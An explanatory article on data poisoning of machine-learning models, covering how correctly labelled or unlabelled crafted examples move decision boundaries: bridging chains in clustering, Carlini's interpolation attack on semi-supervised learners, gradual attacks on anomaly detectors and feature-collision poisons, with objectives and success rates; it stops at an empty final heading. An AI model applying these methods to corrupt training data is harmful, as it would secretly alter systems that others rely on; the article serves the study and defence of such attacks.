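# Moving a Model's Concept Boundaries with Crafted Intermediate Training Examples

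## What is a concept boundary, and how can correctly labelled data move it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into dogs and fish. A learning algorithm fits the sorting rule to training examples, most of which carry a label naming their category, and the finished model applies the rule to new inputs. A boundary is where the model's answer changes from one category to another. Because the training examples determine where the boundary falls, a person who can add or alter a few of them can shift it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006.

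The crude way to poison a model is to mislabel its training examples. If a picture of a fish is labelled "dog", a large enough network will memorise the wrong label. Less obviously, an attacker can change how the model classifies some other, unaltered input by adding only correctly labelled examples. The explanation is mostly geometric.

### Features and the flat boundary

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe an image classifier in two parts, and the division is a standard one. All the layers except the last compute a function $h$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the image's features. In InceptionV3, a widely used image network, the list has 2,048 entries. The space of all such lists is the feature space, and inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together in it.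 The last layer is linear. For each class $c$ it holds a list of weights $w_c$ and a single number $b_c$, and it computes a score:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest score. The boundary between class A and class B is therefore the set of points where the two scores tie:

$$(w_A - w_B) \cdot h(x) + (b_A - b_B) = 0$$

This surface is the concept boundary. It is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and still flat with 2,048, with A's score higher on one side and B's on the other. In pixel space the same boundary can be highly irregular, because $h$ is not linear. The term "concept" also covers distinctions beyond labelled classes. For example, a language model that answers some requests and declines others has a boundary too, even though no output unit is named "decline". Usage varies a little between authors. *Space Explanations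 of Neural Network Classification* (2025), for instance, uses "feature space" for the raw inputs and defines the decision boundary there.

Retraining can change a model's answer for an unaltered input in two ways. It can change the weights of the last layer, which moves the surface but leaves the features where they were. This happens in transfer learning when a developer freezes $h$ in a trained network and fits only a new output layer. Retraining can also change $h$ itself, which can move the input's features across a surface that hardly shifts. This is possible in end-to-end training, where every layer can change.

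### Clean labels, dirty labels and budgets

Dirty-label poisoning uses crafted examples with wrong labels, while clean-label poisoning gives every crafted example the label a careful human would give it. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech". Someone inspecting the data may notice that error, but they would find no error in a harmless tweet with the same label.

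Attackers keep labels clean both for stealth and because they often don't control the labels. When someone submits a file to a malware database, for example, an antivirus engine decides whether it is labelled malicious. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), which gave clean-label attacks their name, describes a hypothetical attacker who leaves images on the web for a data-collecting bot to find. *SAGE* (2026) cites an estimate that a person buying expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web images.

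"Correctly labelled" can mean two things. Shafahi and colleagues use it to mean that the label looks right to an expert observer, while the mathematical analysis in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) requires the label to agree with the true rule the learner is trying to recover. The visual standard is looser and can be abused. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced two published "clean-label" attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, they got an unrecognisable image of a cat and an image of an airplane heavily obscured by noise. Their own benchmark allows each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

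The poison budget is the number of crafted examples, or their share of the training data. The share alone is a poor guide to how well an attack will work. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, attack success changed with no consistent trend.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. The exact definition varies between studies. Shafahi and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the model assigns the target to the class the attacker chose, so if the attacker wants an airplane classified as a frog and the model classifies it as a ship, the attempt fails. Some of the best-known early experiments ran only 30 trials per setting, which gives a measured rate of 60% a standard error of about nine percentage points.

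### Three aims, and how a backdoor differs

The attacker's narrowest aim is to change the model's answer for one target example, such as a competitor's email or one person's face at a staffed entrance. The attacker usually wants the model's other answers to stay the same. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) measures collateral damage as the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. A discreet attacker keeps this ratio close to 1.

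An attacker can also have a wider aim, which is to change the model's predictions for a whole class or subgroup. NIST calls the subgroup case subpopulation poisoning. The attacker defines the subgroup by shared attributes or as a cluster in feature space, and the change extends to members the attacker has never seen.

The third aim is to change what a concept means to the model. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants a sentiment-analysis model to associate its brand with good feelings. The company could use favourable articles that contain no lies, since "positive" is the correct label for each of them. Its target is the association itself rather than any particular article.

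The three aims above differ from a backdoor because they change the model's answer to an unaltered input. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a particular string of characters. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to interfere with both the training data and, later, the input. Backdoors exist in both clean-label and dirty-label versions, so clean labels don't show whether an attack is a backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues write that their unaltered target gains a "backdoor" into another class, but their attack uses no trigger and so is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

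### What the attacker knows and can do

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Most poisoning research assumes an attacker somewhere between these two, and Suciu and colleagues describe such attackers along four dimensions. Three are the attacker's knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples. The fourth, which they call leverage, is the set of features the attacker can modify.

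Two further studies make very different assumptions about what an attacker can do. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, considers an attacker who adds unlabelled examples. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers the reverse of the clean-label case, in which the attacker can change only the labels.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
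|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | The network and its weights, but not the training data | Add subtly altered images, which other people label |
| Blum and colleagues | The training set, the true labelling rule and the target | Add correctly labelled examples, often without limit, but alter none |
| Suciu and colleagues | Some of the features, algorithm and data, varied by experiment | Add crafted examples within the limits of leverage; an outside authority labels them |
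| Carlini | The type of network, the training algorithm and some labelled data | Add unlabelled examples, fewer than 1% of the unlabelled set |
| *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers* | The family of possible models, but not the training procedure or weights | Flip labels |

Poisoning attacks can work much better when the attacker knows the model's architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three attacks that succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials under roughly their original conditions. When they tried the same poisons on architectures other than the one used to craft them, all three attacks succeeded in less than 20% of trials.

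### One point or a hundred and one

Suppose each input has a single feature, so the feature space is a line. Class A has 100 training examples at 0, and class B has 100 at 10. The true boundary, which the learner cannot observe, is at 6.25. Anything below it is an A, and anything above it is a B. The target is at 6.5, so it is a B. The attacker may add examples to class A but must label them correctly, so every added point must be below 6.25.

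A maximum-margin classifier puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. On the clean data, the boundary is at 5, and the classifier correctly labels the target B. The attacker then adds one point at 6 with its true label, A. The nearest B example is still at 10, so the boundary moves to 8, and the classifier now mislabels the target as A. The clean model wrongly assigned everything between 5 and 6.25 to B. The poisoned model gets that range right, but wrongly assigns everything between 6.25 and 8 to A.

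Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin boundary when plain gradient descent trains it on data that a flat surface can separate. Logistic regression is a standard way to fit a linear output layer. Its penalty on a correctly classified example falls exponentially with the example's distance from the boundary, and the fall gets steeper as the weights grow. Late in training, only the closest examples still affect the boundary appreciably, so the hundred A examples at 0 have almost no effect compared with the one at 6. The convergence is very slow, however, and Soudry and colleagues point out that other optimisers, such as Adam, change the result. The boundary at 8 is therefore a limit, and a particular training run may end with the boundary elsewhere.

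Take instead a classifier that compares an input's distance to the two class averages. Its clean boundary is also 5. One added point at 6 moves A's average from 0 to about 0.06 and the boundary to about 5.03, so the target is safe, and the classifier even gets the added point itself wrong. With $n$ added points the average of A is $6n/(100+n)$. The boundary lies halfway between that average and 10, so it passes 6.5 only when the average exceeds 3:

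$$\frac{6n}{100+n} > 3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > 100$$

The attacker needs 101 points. That is a third of the enlarged training set, where the maximum-margin attack needed half a percent.

Papyan and colleagues found that real networks also approach this rule of choosing the nearest class average when they are trained long past the point of zero training error. They tested image classifiers from three families of network on seven datasets. The finding doesn't show that such networks resist small numbers of poisons, because in those experiments the features moved during training until the examples of each class nearly coincided, whereas the points on this line stay fixed.

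A more cautious rule makes this attack impossible on the line. The classifier extends A only as far as the furthest A example in its training data. Truthful A points can push that boundary up to 6.25 but never past it, so they can't get the target misclassified. The drawback is that the classifier labels every input above 0 as B until some example shows otherwise. Blum and colleagues prove that rules of this kind are safe for a whole family of problems, but they also give an example in which an attacker can get almost any target misclassified. In that example, every point between 0 and 1 is truly negative, and the learner labels the longest stretch without a negative example as positive. The attacker adds correctly labelled negatives everywhere except around the target, until the gap that contains it is the longest one left. None of the added examples needs to be near the target.

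So the question of how many examples suffice has no answer until someone specifies the learning rule.

### Bridges and collisions

The point at 6 is a bridging example because it lies between two groups and extends one group's label towards the other. Strictly, "bridging" means using a chain of intermediates. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, credit the idea to Dutrisac and Skillicorn, who added points between two clusters of unlabelled data so that a clustering algorithm would merge them. Carlini applied it to models that train on pseudo-labels, the labels that a model guesses for unlabelled examples. The single point on the line was enough because it was already labelled, but a lone unlabelled point near the boundary can fail because the model guesses its label correctly. A path of unlabelled points that starts from a labelled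 example can carry that example's label to the target.

Feature collision is similar to bridging but works in feature space. On the line, the attacker could go no further than 6.25 because an input's position determined its true label. In a neural network, people judge the label from the pixels, while the output layer receives only $h(x)$. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph of a frog so slightly that it still looks like a frog, yet give it nearly the same features as a particular airplane. On the line, this would be like placing an A example at 6.5, the target's exact position, where even the cautious rule would fail. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a dog-versus-fish classifier with frozen features. Retraining the output layer with one such image in the data rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average.

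## Why does a chain of intermediate examples join two groups?

Bridging attacks began with clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabeled examples into groups by similarity alone. Malware analysts use clustering to find families of related programs among thousands of samples, and investigators use it to look for unusual groups in large sets of records. In *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) considered people who want to evade this kind of search. These people try to look ordinary but don't quite succeed, so their records tend to form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones. Dutrisac and Skillicorn showed that adding a few carefully chosen records could subvert even fairly sophisticated clustering algorithms. One way is to place these records in the gap between two clusters.

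### Three points across a gap

The effect is easiest to see in single-linkage clustering. The algorithm starts with each example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It measures the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members, however far apart the rest are. Merging stops once all the remaining clusters are further apart than a distance the analyst has set. Two examples therefore end up in the same cluster exactly when a chain of examples connects them with no step longer than that distance.

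Suppose the nearest members of two clusters are 10 units apart and the merging distance is 3. The clusters stay separate. An attacker then adds three points in the gap, at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Every step across the gap is now 2.5 units, and the algorithm merges everything into one cluster. Two points would not be enough, because even with perfect spacing they leave steps of 3.33. For a gap $g$ and a merging distance $t$, the attacker needs

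$$m = \left\lceil \frac{g}{t} \right\rceil - 1$$

points, where the brackets mean rounding up. The size of the clusters does not appear in the formula, so the same three points would join two clusters of a hundred examples or two clusters of a million. An attacker who doesn't know the merging distance can guess low and pay a little more. Planning for a merging distance of 2, for example, takes four points.

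Single linkage is unusually easy to bridge because it compares clusters only by their nearest members. Three points would barely move the average of a large cluster, and Biggio and colleagues thought in 2013, without testing it, that algorithms built on averages, such as k-means, might resist this kind of poisoning better. But *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, from 2020, proves that moving a single example near the boundary between two clusters can cause k-means to put other, unaltered examples in the wrong cluster.

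### Digits and malware

In the 2013 experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows the data, the features and the algorithm. When single linkage leaves $k$ clusters, $k-1$ shortest links would have joined them, and the midpoint of each link is a candidate bridging example. The attacker adds the candidate that most changes which pairs of examples share a cluster, then repeats the search on the enlarged dataset.

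One experiment used 330 handwritten images of each of the digits 0, 1 and 6, which initially formed three clean clusters. The attacker could add up to ten images, or 1% of the data. The first few were blends that resembled both of the digits they were meant to connect. Adding just two images, about 0.2% of the data, ruined the clustering by breaking each digit's cluster into about 33 pieces. The digits hardly merged, since nearly every piece still contained only one digit.

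This probably happened because of how the experiment chose the number of clusters. After each addition, the algorithm could change its merging distance to whatever value best reproduced the original clusters. Once a bridge connects the 0s to the 6s in short steps, any merging distance longer than those steps joins them into one cluster. A shorter distance keeps them apart but also breaks the 0s and the 6s into many small clusters.

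The same thing happened with malware. Each run took 475 malicious programs, described by six features of their web traffic, such as the average length of the addresses they requested. These formed about nine clusters. With 25 added samples, or 5%, the best attacks raised the number to between 20 and 25, again mostly by splitting clusters. Points placed at random did no damage in either experiment because each became its own cluster, so the damage depended on where the points were placed.

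A further test with digits shows this more directly. The attacker tried to make 100 images of the digit 3 join the cluster of 6s by moving each image a limited distance towards the nearest 6. At a limit of about 3 to 4 units, the 3s joined the 6s. When Biggio and colleagues raised the limit above 4, some of the 3s separated again. At the lower limit, some of the altered images had stopped partway and connected the other 3s to the 6s. At the higher limit, these images moved closer to the 6s, which left a gap between them and the other 3s.

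Clusters did merge outright a year later in a more realistic study, *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014). The study attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that runs malware in a sealed environment, records what it does and clusters the recordings. This time the researchers set the merging distance beforehand on a separate half of the data, so the algorithm could not shorten that distance to keep bridged clusters apart. On malware collected up to 2009, poison amounting to 2% of the data, or about 30 programs, reduced 40 clusters to 5. At 5%, all the data merged into a single cluster.

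The attacker in that study had to build working malware, which made midpoints harder to reach. Malheur records each type of action as either present or absent, so a program can't be moved partway along a feature. The attacker could add actions to an existing malicious program but not remove any, since that might break it. To bridge two programs, the attacker copied one and added actions from the other until the copy was about equally far from both. Sometimes the copy ended up further from each program than they were from each other, so it couldn't serve as a bridge. This seems to have limited the attack on a newer collection of 657 samples from five malware families prominent in 2013. The attack did some damage and then stalled, because its candidate points lay too far from their neighbours and formed their own clusters. Biggio and colleagues suspected that the smaller number of features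 left the attacker with fewer ways to build a midpoint.

### From a labelled image to a target

A clustering attack can join two groups, but the attacker cannot choose what the model calls them because the groups have no labels. If one end of the chain has a label, the attacker can make that choice.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, because labelling images costs more than collecting them. The three leading techniques in 2021, MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, all used pseudo-labels, which are the model's own guesses, and training treated these guesses much like labels from a person. UDA uses a guess only once the model's confidence in it reaches 95%. Since the model's current guesses determine what it learns next, an early mistake can lead to more mistakes.

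Carlini built an attack on this feedback and called it interpolation consistency poisoning. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a dog, the target, as a bird. The attacker picks a photograph $x'$ that the training set correctly labels "bird" and blends it pixel by pixel with the target $x^*$:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

The blend is the bird at $\alpha = 0$ and the dog at $\alpha = 1$, and in between it looks like a double exposure. The attacker adds a series of these blends and the target to the unlabelled data. None of these images has a label, so the distinction between clean and dirty labels does not apply.

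The model soon learns from the labelled data to classify $x'$ as a bird. The first blend is almost identical to $x'$, and small changes to a network's input usually change its output only slightly. Training strengthens this tendency, because these techniques also train on slightly altered copies of each image. The model therefore starts to predict "bird" for the first blend. As its confidence grows, training begins to treat that blend as a labelled bird, which leads the model to predict "bird" for the next blend too. This repeats along the path until the model classifies the dog as a bird.

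Carlini checked this account by recording the model's predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data) in one FixMatch run. At the start, the model gave every image on the path a 10% chance of being in the attacker's class, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs, it had begun to classify the labelled end correctly. The prediction then spread to the blends in order along the path, and the target began to change class around epoch 80. By the end, the boundary had moved to enclose the whole path, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed the same.

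Much as in single linkage clustering, the path works only if each step is short enough. The longest workable step depends on how far the model's confidence spreads around an example during training, rather than on a merging distance that someone sets. Carlini could not calculate this limit. Attempts to compute the best positions for the images failed because the effect of each image depended on which others were present.

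### How often it worked

Carlini tested the attack on three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN has about 604,000 pictures of house numbers. Both are fully labelled, so Carlini discarded all but 40 of the labels for the main experiment. STL-10 was designed for semi-supervised learning and has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images. An attempt succeeded only if the trained model gave the target the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the number of successes in eight attempts, by the share of the unlabelled data that was poison.

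| Technique | Dataset | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| MixMatch | SVHN | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| MixMatch | STL-10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| UDA | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| UDA | SVHN | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| FixMatch | SVHN | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| FixMatch | STL-10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Averaged across the table, the attack success rate is 67% at a budget of 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. Carlini tested seven techniques, but these averages cover only the three most accurate. The other four appear only in a separate comparison on CIFAR-10.

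With only eight attempts per cell, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to more than 99%, so the differences between neighbouring cells mean little. Carlini had a practical reason for stopping at eight, since a single FixMatch run took 20 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10. The overall pattern is more reliable than any one cell, because the success rate rises or holds steady as the budget grows in every row.

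Carlini tested how much the choice of images matters in a larger experiment, pairing 40 labelled images with 40 targets from CIFAR-10 and training a separate FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs. Each run used half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual number of epochs to save computation, and the success rate fell to 51%. Attempts to get the target classified as a bird or a cat succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a horse. Success varied even more between individual images. Some targets almost never changed class, while some labelled images could poison nearly any target. Carlini found no explanation for this and no way to pick a good starting image except by trying it.

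### Where the path breaks

The spacing of the blends had a large effect when the attacker inserted few of them. Carlini compared eleven spacing rules, using FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. When the blends amounted to 0.1% of the unlabelled data, spacing them evenly succeeded in four of eight attempts. The best rule, which placed them three times as densely at the labelled end as at the target, succeeded in seven.

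With 50 images, a rule that crowded them much more heavily around the labelled end, with density proportional to $(1-\alpha)^2$, never succeeded. The label typically spread about nine-tenths of the way along the path and stopped. This is unsurprising, because that rule puts on average only 0.05 of an image in the last tenth of the path, not counting the target itself, while the best rule puts nearly three there. When the images were instead sparse near the labelled example, the label usually failed to start spreading, but whenever it got past the first quarter of the path, it reached the target.

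With five times as many images, each of the eleven rules succeeded at least six times out of eight, so a bigger budget can make up for poor spacing, much as extra points in a gap make up for not knowing the merging distance. Carlini used the winning rule in all the other experiments. The FixMatch result on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% comes from the same setting in which that rule won, so it is the best result from eleven rules, each tried eight times, and probably overstates the attack's success a little.

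For a fixed budget, one path to the target always worked better than several paths from different labelled images. Adding random noise to the blends so that no two were identical did not help, and large amounts of noise did harm. Including the same image twice was more effective than including it once, because the model trained on it twice as often. Even with a well-built path, the label sometimes stopped spreading partway along it, and late in training the model's guesses stopped changing.

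A person skimming the data could easily spot double exposures. To avoid them, Carlini used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Similar lists give similar pictures, so gradually changing one list into another produces a series of plausible pictures between the two. Carlini found lists that nearly reproduced the two end images, generated the path between them and used blending to cover the small remaining differences at each end. The attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts on CIFAR-10, but with a budget of 1%, ten times the smallest budget in the main experiment. The result therefore shows that a less conspicuous path can work, but not that it can work with as few inserted examples.

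The attacker also needs to know one labelled example. Carlini first tried starting the path from an unlabelled photograph of the desired class. The two ends always finished with the same label, but it was usually neither of their true classes. Because neither end had a fixed label, some blend in the middle would happen to pass the confidence threshold as, say, a frog, and that label would then spread in both directions.

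To fix this, Carlini connected the starting photograph to several other images by separate paths, which made the model more likely to classify the photograph correctly before learning another label for it. With these extra paths, the attack gave the target the chosen label in 24 of 48 attempts at a budget of 1%, and in 17 of 48 at 0.5%. The model misclassified the target in every attempt. Not knowing the labelled data would therefore be a serious handicap for an attacker who needs a particular wrong label, but only a small one for an attacker who just wants a face or a file to go unrecognised.

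An attacker who knows the model can shorten the path. Developers often take a model that someone else has trained and continue training it on new data. Instead of beginning with a real bird, an attacker who has that starting model can search for the smallest change to the target that makes the model classify it as a bird, and use the result as the first image on the path. This image is already very close to the target. In Carlini's test, this version succeeded in eight of ten attempts at 0.1%, and the target changed class very quickly.

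### Why better learners were easier to poison

Carlini compared all seven techniques on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and a budget of 0.2%, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely succeeded against the four older techniques, which reached an accuracy of about 60% at best, and it never succeeded against one of them, Mean Teacher.

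Carlini hypothesized that the better techniques extract more meaning from the unlabelled data. A technique that learns little from unlabelled images will also learn little from poisoned ones. Carlini concluded that better training methods were unlikely to solve the problem and could make it worse.

Carlini notes that the attack may have been unintentionally tuned to the recent techniques, since most of the development work used them, but thought this unlikely for such a simple attack. When Carlini deliberately weakened the three recent techniques until their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, the attack succeeded less often, which seems to support the hypothesis that higher accuracy makes a technique more vulnerable. But the weakening involved a smaller model and fewer training steps, and fewer steps also give the label less time to spread along the chain. Shorter training had already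 reduced the success rate in the experiment with 1,600 models. The link between higher accuracy and greater vulnerability therefore looks real across these seven techniques, but the weakened models don't show that accuracy itself is the cause.

The finding also applies to techniques, not to every way of making a model more accurate. Extra labels improve accuracy too, but they tended to make the attack harder. When Carlini raised the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 40 to 4,000 and kept the budget at 0.1%, successes out of eight attempts fell from five to one against MixMatch and from five to two against UDA. FixMatch stayed at seven, and on SVHN the extra labels made little difference to any of the three. The declines fit the idea that a model is more vulnerable when it relies more on its own predictions, since a model with more labels has fewer to predict.

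### Spreading the path over time

Carlini's attacker supplies all the intermediate examples at once, and the label spreads along them during a single training run. If operators regularly retrain a model on new data, an attacker can supply the examples a few at a time. Security researchers studied this gradual attack well before semi-supervised image classifiers became accurate, mostly in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything too different. Normal activity changes, so operators keep retraining these detectors on recent data, some of which an attacker may have produced.

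Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, called the gradual version a "boiling frog" strategy, after the story of the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Their detector monitored traffic on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. It found the four main patterns of variation in a week's traffic and flagged later traffic that those patterns explained poorly. The attacker controlled one hub and planned to flood a particular route. For weeks beforehand, the attacker sent irregular junk traffic along that route so that large swings there became part of the normal pattern.

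On clean data the detector missed 4% of floods. After one week in which the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead raised the volume by only 5% each week for three weeks, it missed 50%. The slower attack thus gave a better chance of evasion with a smaller increase in any one week. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a defence that the same group went on to develop.

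*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how many crafted examples an attacker would need to defeat a simpler detector. This detector averages its training examples and accepts anything within a distance $r$ of that average, so the region it accepts is a ball. The attacker wants to move the ball until it covers an exploit that lies outside it. The best move is to submit a harmless point on the ball's edge, on the line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts the point and adds it to the training data, which shifts the centre slightly towards the exploit. The edge moves with the centre, so the next point can be a little closer to the exploit.

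How fast the ball moves depends on what the detector forgets. Let $n$ be the number of training examples at the start, $i$ the number of attack points and $D_i$ the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii of the ball. If the detector keeps every example forever, Kloft and Laskov show that

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector keeps only $n$ examples and makes room for each new one by discarding an average one, then

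$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

and the number grows only in proportion. With 1,000 initial examples, moving the ball by three radii takes at least 19,000 points against the detector that never forgets, but 3,000 against the one with a fixed memory. Discarding the oldest example, or a random one, gives the attacker essentially the same advantage. Keeping everything is safer, but it defeats the purpose of retraining, because old data eventually outweigh any genuine change.

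Those formulas assume that all the new data come from the attacker. In practice ordinary users keep sending requests as well, and these pull the centre back towards its original position. If the attacker supplies a fixed share $\nu$ of the traffic and the detector goes on accepting the ordinary requests, the expected displacement never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

At a share of 5%, this is about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The attack cannot reach an exploit that lies further outside the ball than that.

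Kloft and Laskov applied this limit to real web requests and 20 types of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the ball, so the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the exploit. They then simulated the attack for an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. Even 5% of the traffic is a lot on a busy website, so a slow attack on this kind of detector can still require many requests.

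Carlini's path meets much less of this resistance. Many other images influence the pseudo-label of each ordinary unlabelled image, whereas the blended images mainly influence one another. Carlini also used this difference to detect the blends. Because few ordinary images pull the blends back towards their true classes, about 50 blends among 50,000 images could be enough.

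## How does a feature collision carry one example across the boundary?

Carlini's path needs dozens of images because each blend extends the label only to images close to it. A feature collision can work with one image. If a photograph still looks like a frog but nearly matches a particular airplane in feature space, training on it with the correct label "frog" can make the model classify that airplane as a frog too.

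### The objective

Shafahi and colleagues wrote this search as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target $x_t$ and a base image $x_b$, which is an ordinary member of the class the attacker wants the target to fall into. With $h$ again standing for every layer except the last, the crafted image is

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|h(x) - h(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the crafted image and those of the target. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of the crafted image and those of the base, and keeping it small makes a person label the image as the base class. The number $\beta$ balances the two terms. If it is too large, the image barely differs from the base and its features stay far from the target's. If it is too small, the changes become visible.

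The search starts from the base image and alternates two steps. The first changes the pixels in the direction that reduces the feature distance fastest. The second takes a weighted average of the result and the base image, which pulls the image back towards looking harmless. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the feature distance fell below 3 units. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

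The search works because small changes to an image's pixels can greatly change its features. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model, exploit the same weakness, but here the attacker alters a training image instead of the target.

Before retraining, the model would classify the crafted frog as an airplane, since its features lie among those of airplanes. Its label is "frog", so training treats that answer as an error. With $h$ frozen, the image's features cannot change, so training can correct the error only by moving the boundary until the image is on the frog side. The target is not in the training data, so training does not penalise the model for moving the boundary past it as well.

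A short calculation gives the distance at which this must happen. Take two classes, the base class A and the target's class B, and write $w = w_A - w_B$ and $b = b_A - b_B$. After retraining, the crafted image is on A's side, so $w \cdot h(x_p) + b$ equals some positive number $m$. For the target,

$$w \cdot h(x_t) + b \;\ge\; m - \|w\|\,\|h(x_t) - h(x_p)\|$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the feature distance between the two images is less than $m/\|w\|$, which is the distance from the crafted image to the boundary. The collision therefore succeeds if the target is closer to the crafted image than the boundary is. The attacker controls how close the two images are, but the rest of the training data helps determine how far the boundary moves.

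### One crafted image among 1,801

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, which they used as a frozen feature extractor. They trained a new output layer to separate dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each plus one crafted image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test photograph as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

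Accuracy on other test images started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. The boundary still rotated by 23 degrees on average, measured as the angle between the output layer's weight vectors after clean and poisoned training. Most of the rotation happened in the first of 100 epochs, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on long or carefully tuned training.

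A variant that limited each pixel's change to 2 levels out of 255 also succeeded every time. When Shafahi and colleagues added cats as a third class, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets they tried.

They warn, however, that attacks on transfer learning will not generally succeed every time. The output layer had 2,048 weights, one for each of InceptionV3's features, but only 1,801 training examples. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, some setting of the weights fits every example exactly, including one that lies deep inside the wrong class. This may also explain how the boundary could rotate so far with so little loss of accuracy, since many different boundaries fit the training data equally well. A developer with far more data than weights might get a boundary that leaves the crafted image on the wrong side.

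Having enough weights does not guarantee success either. Schwarzschild and colleagues later ran the attack on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 training images and a frozen ResNet-18 (a small, widely used image network). A ten-class output layer on this network has about 5,120 weights, about twice the number of training images, but the attack succeeded in only 22 of 100 trials with 25 crafted images. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the attacker has far fewer pixels to adjust than in the photographs InceptionV3 takes. The crafted images' features may therefore not get close enough to the target's.

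These results all depend on $h$ staying fixed. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer train, a single crafted image no longer worked, because retraining moved its features back to its own class.

### Why a collision often misses on an unknown network

In both of these experiments, the attacker had the same network that the developer later used. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, studied attackers who don't have that network. Two networks trained on the same photographs compute different features. A crafted frog that is very close to the airplane in one network's feature space may be farther from it in another's, and a boundary can then pass between the two images.

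Zhu and colleagues tried to make a crafted image collide with the target in an unknown network by making it collide in several substitute networks. The image must match hundreds or thousands of feature values in every substitute network, and with so many constraints, the search tends towards copying the target itself. When they attacked a photograph of a fish using photographs of hooks, the outline of a fish became visible on some of the hooks. The collisions also carried over poorly to networks outside the set.

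Placing an example close to the target also doesn't guarantee that the model will give both the same label. On the earlier number line, with the target at 6.5, an attacker who could place examples labelled A anywhere might put one at 6.4. A boundary at 6.45 would classify that example correctly and still leave the target in B. Two examples at 5 and 8 are much further away, but any single boundary that puts both in A must also put the target in A, because the target lies between them.

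### Surrounding the target

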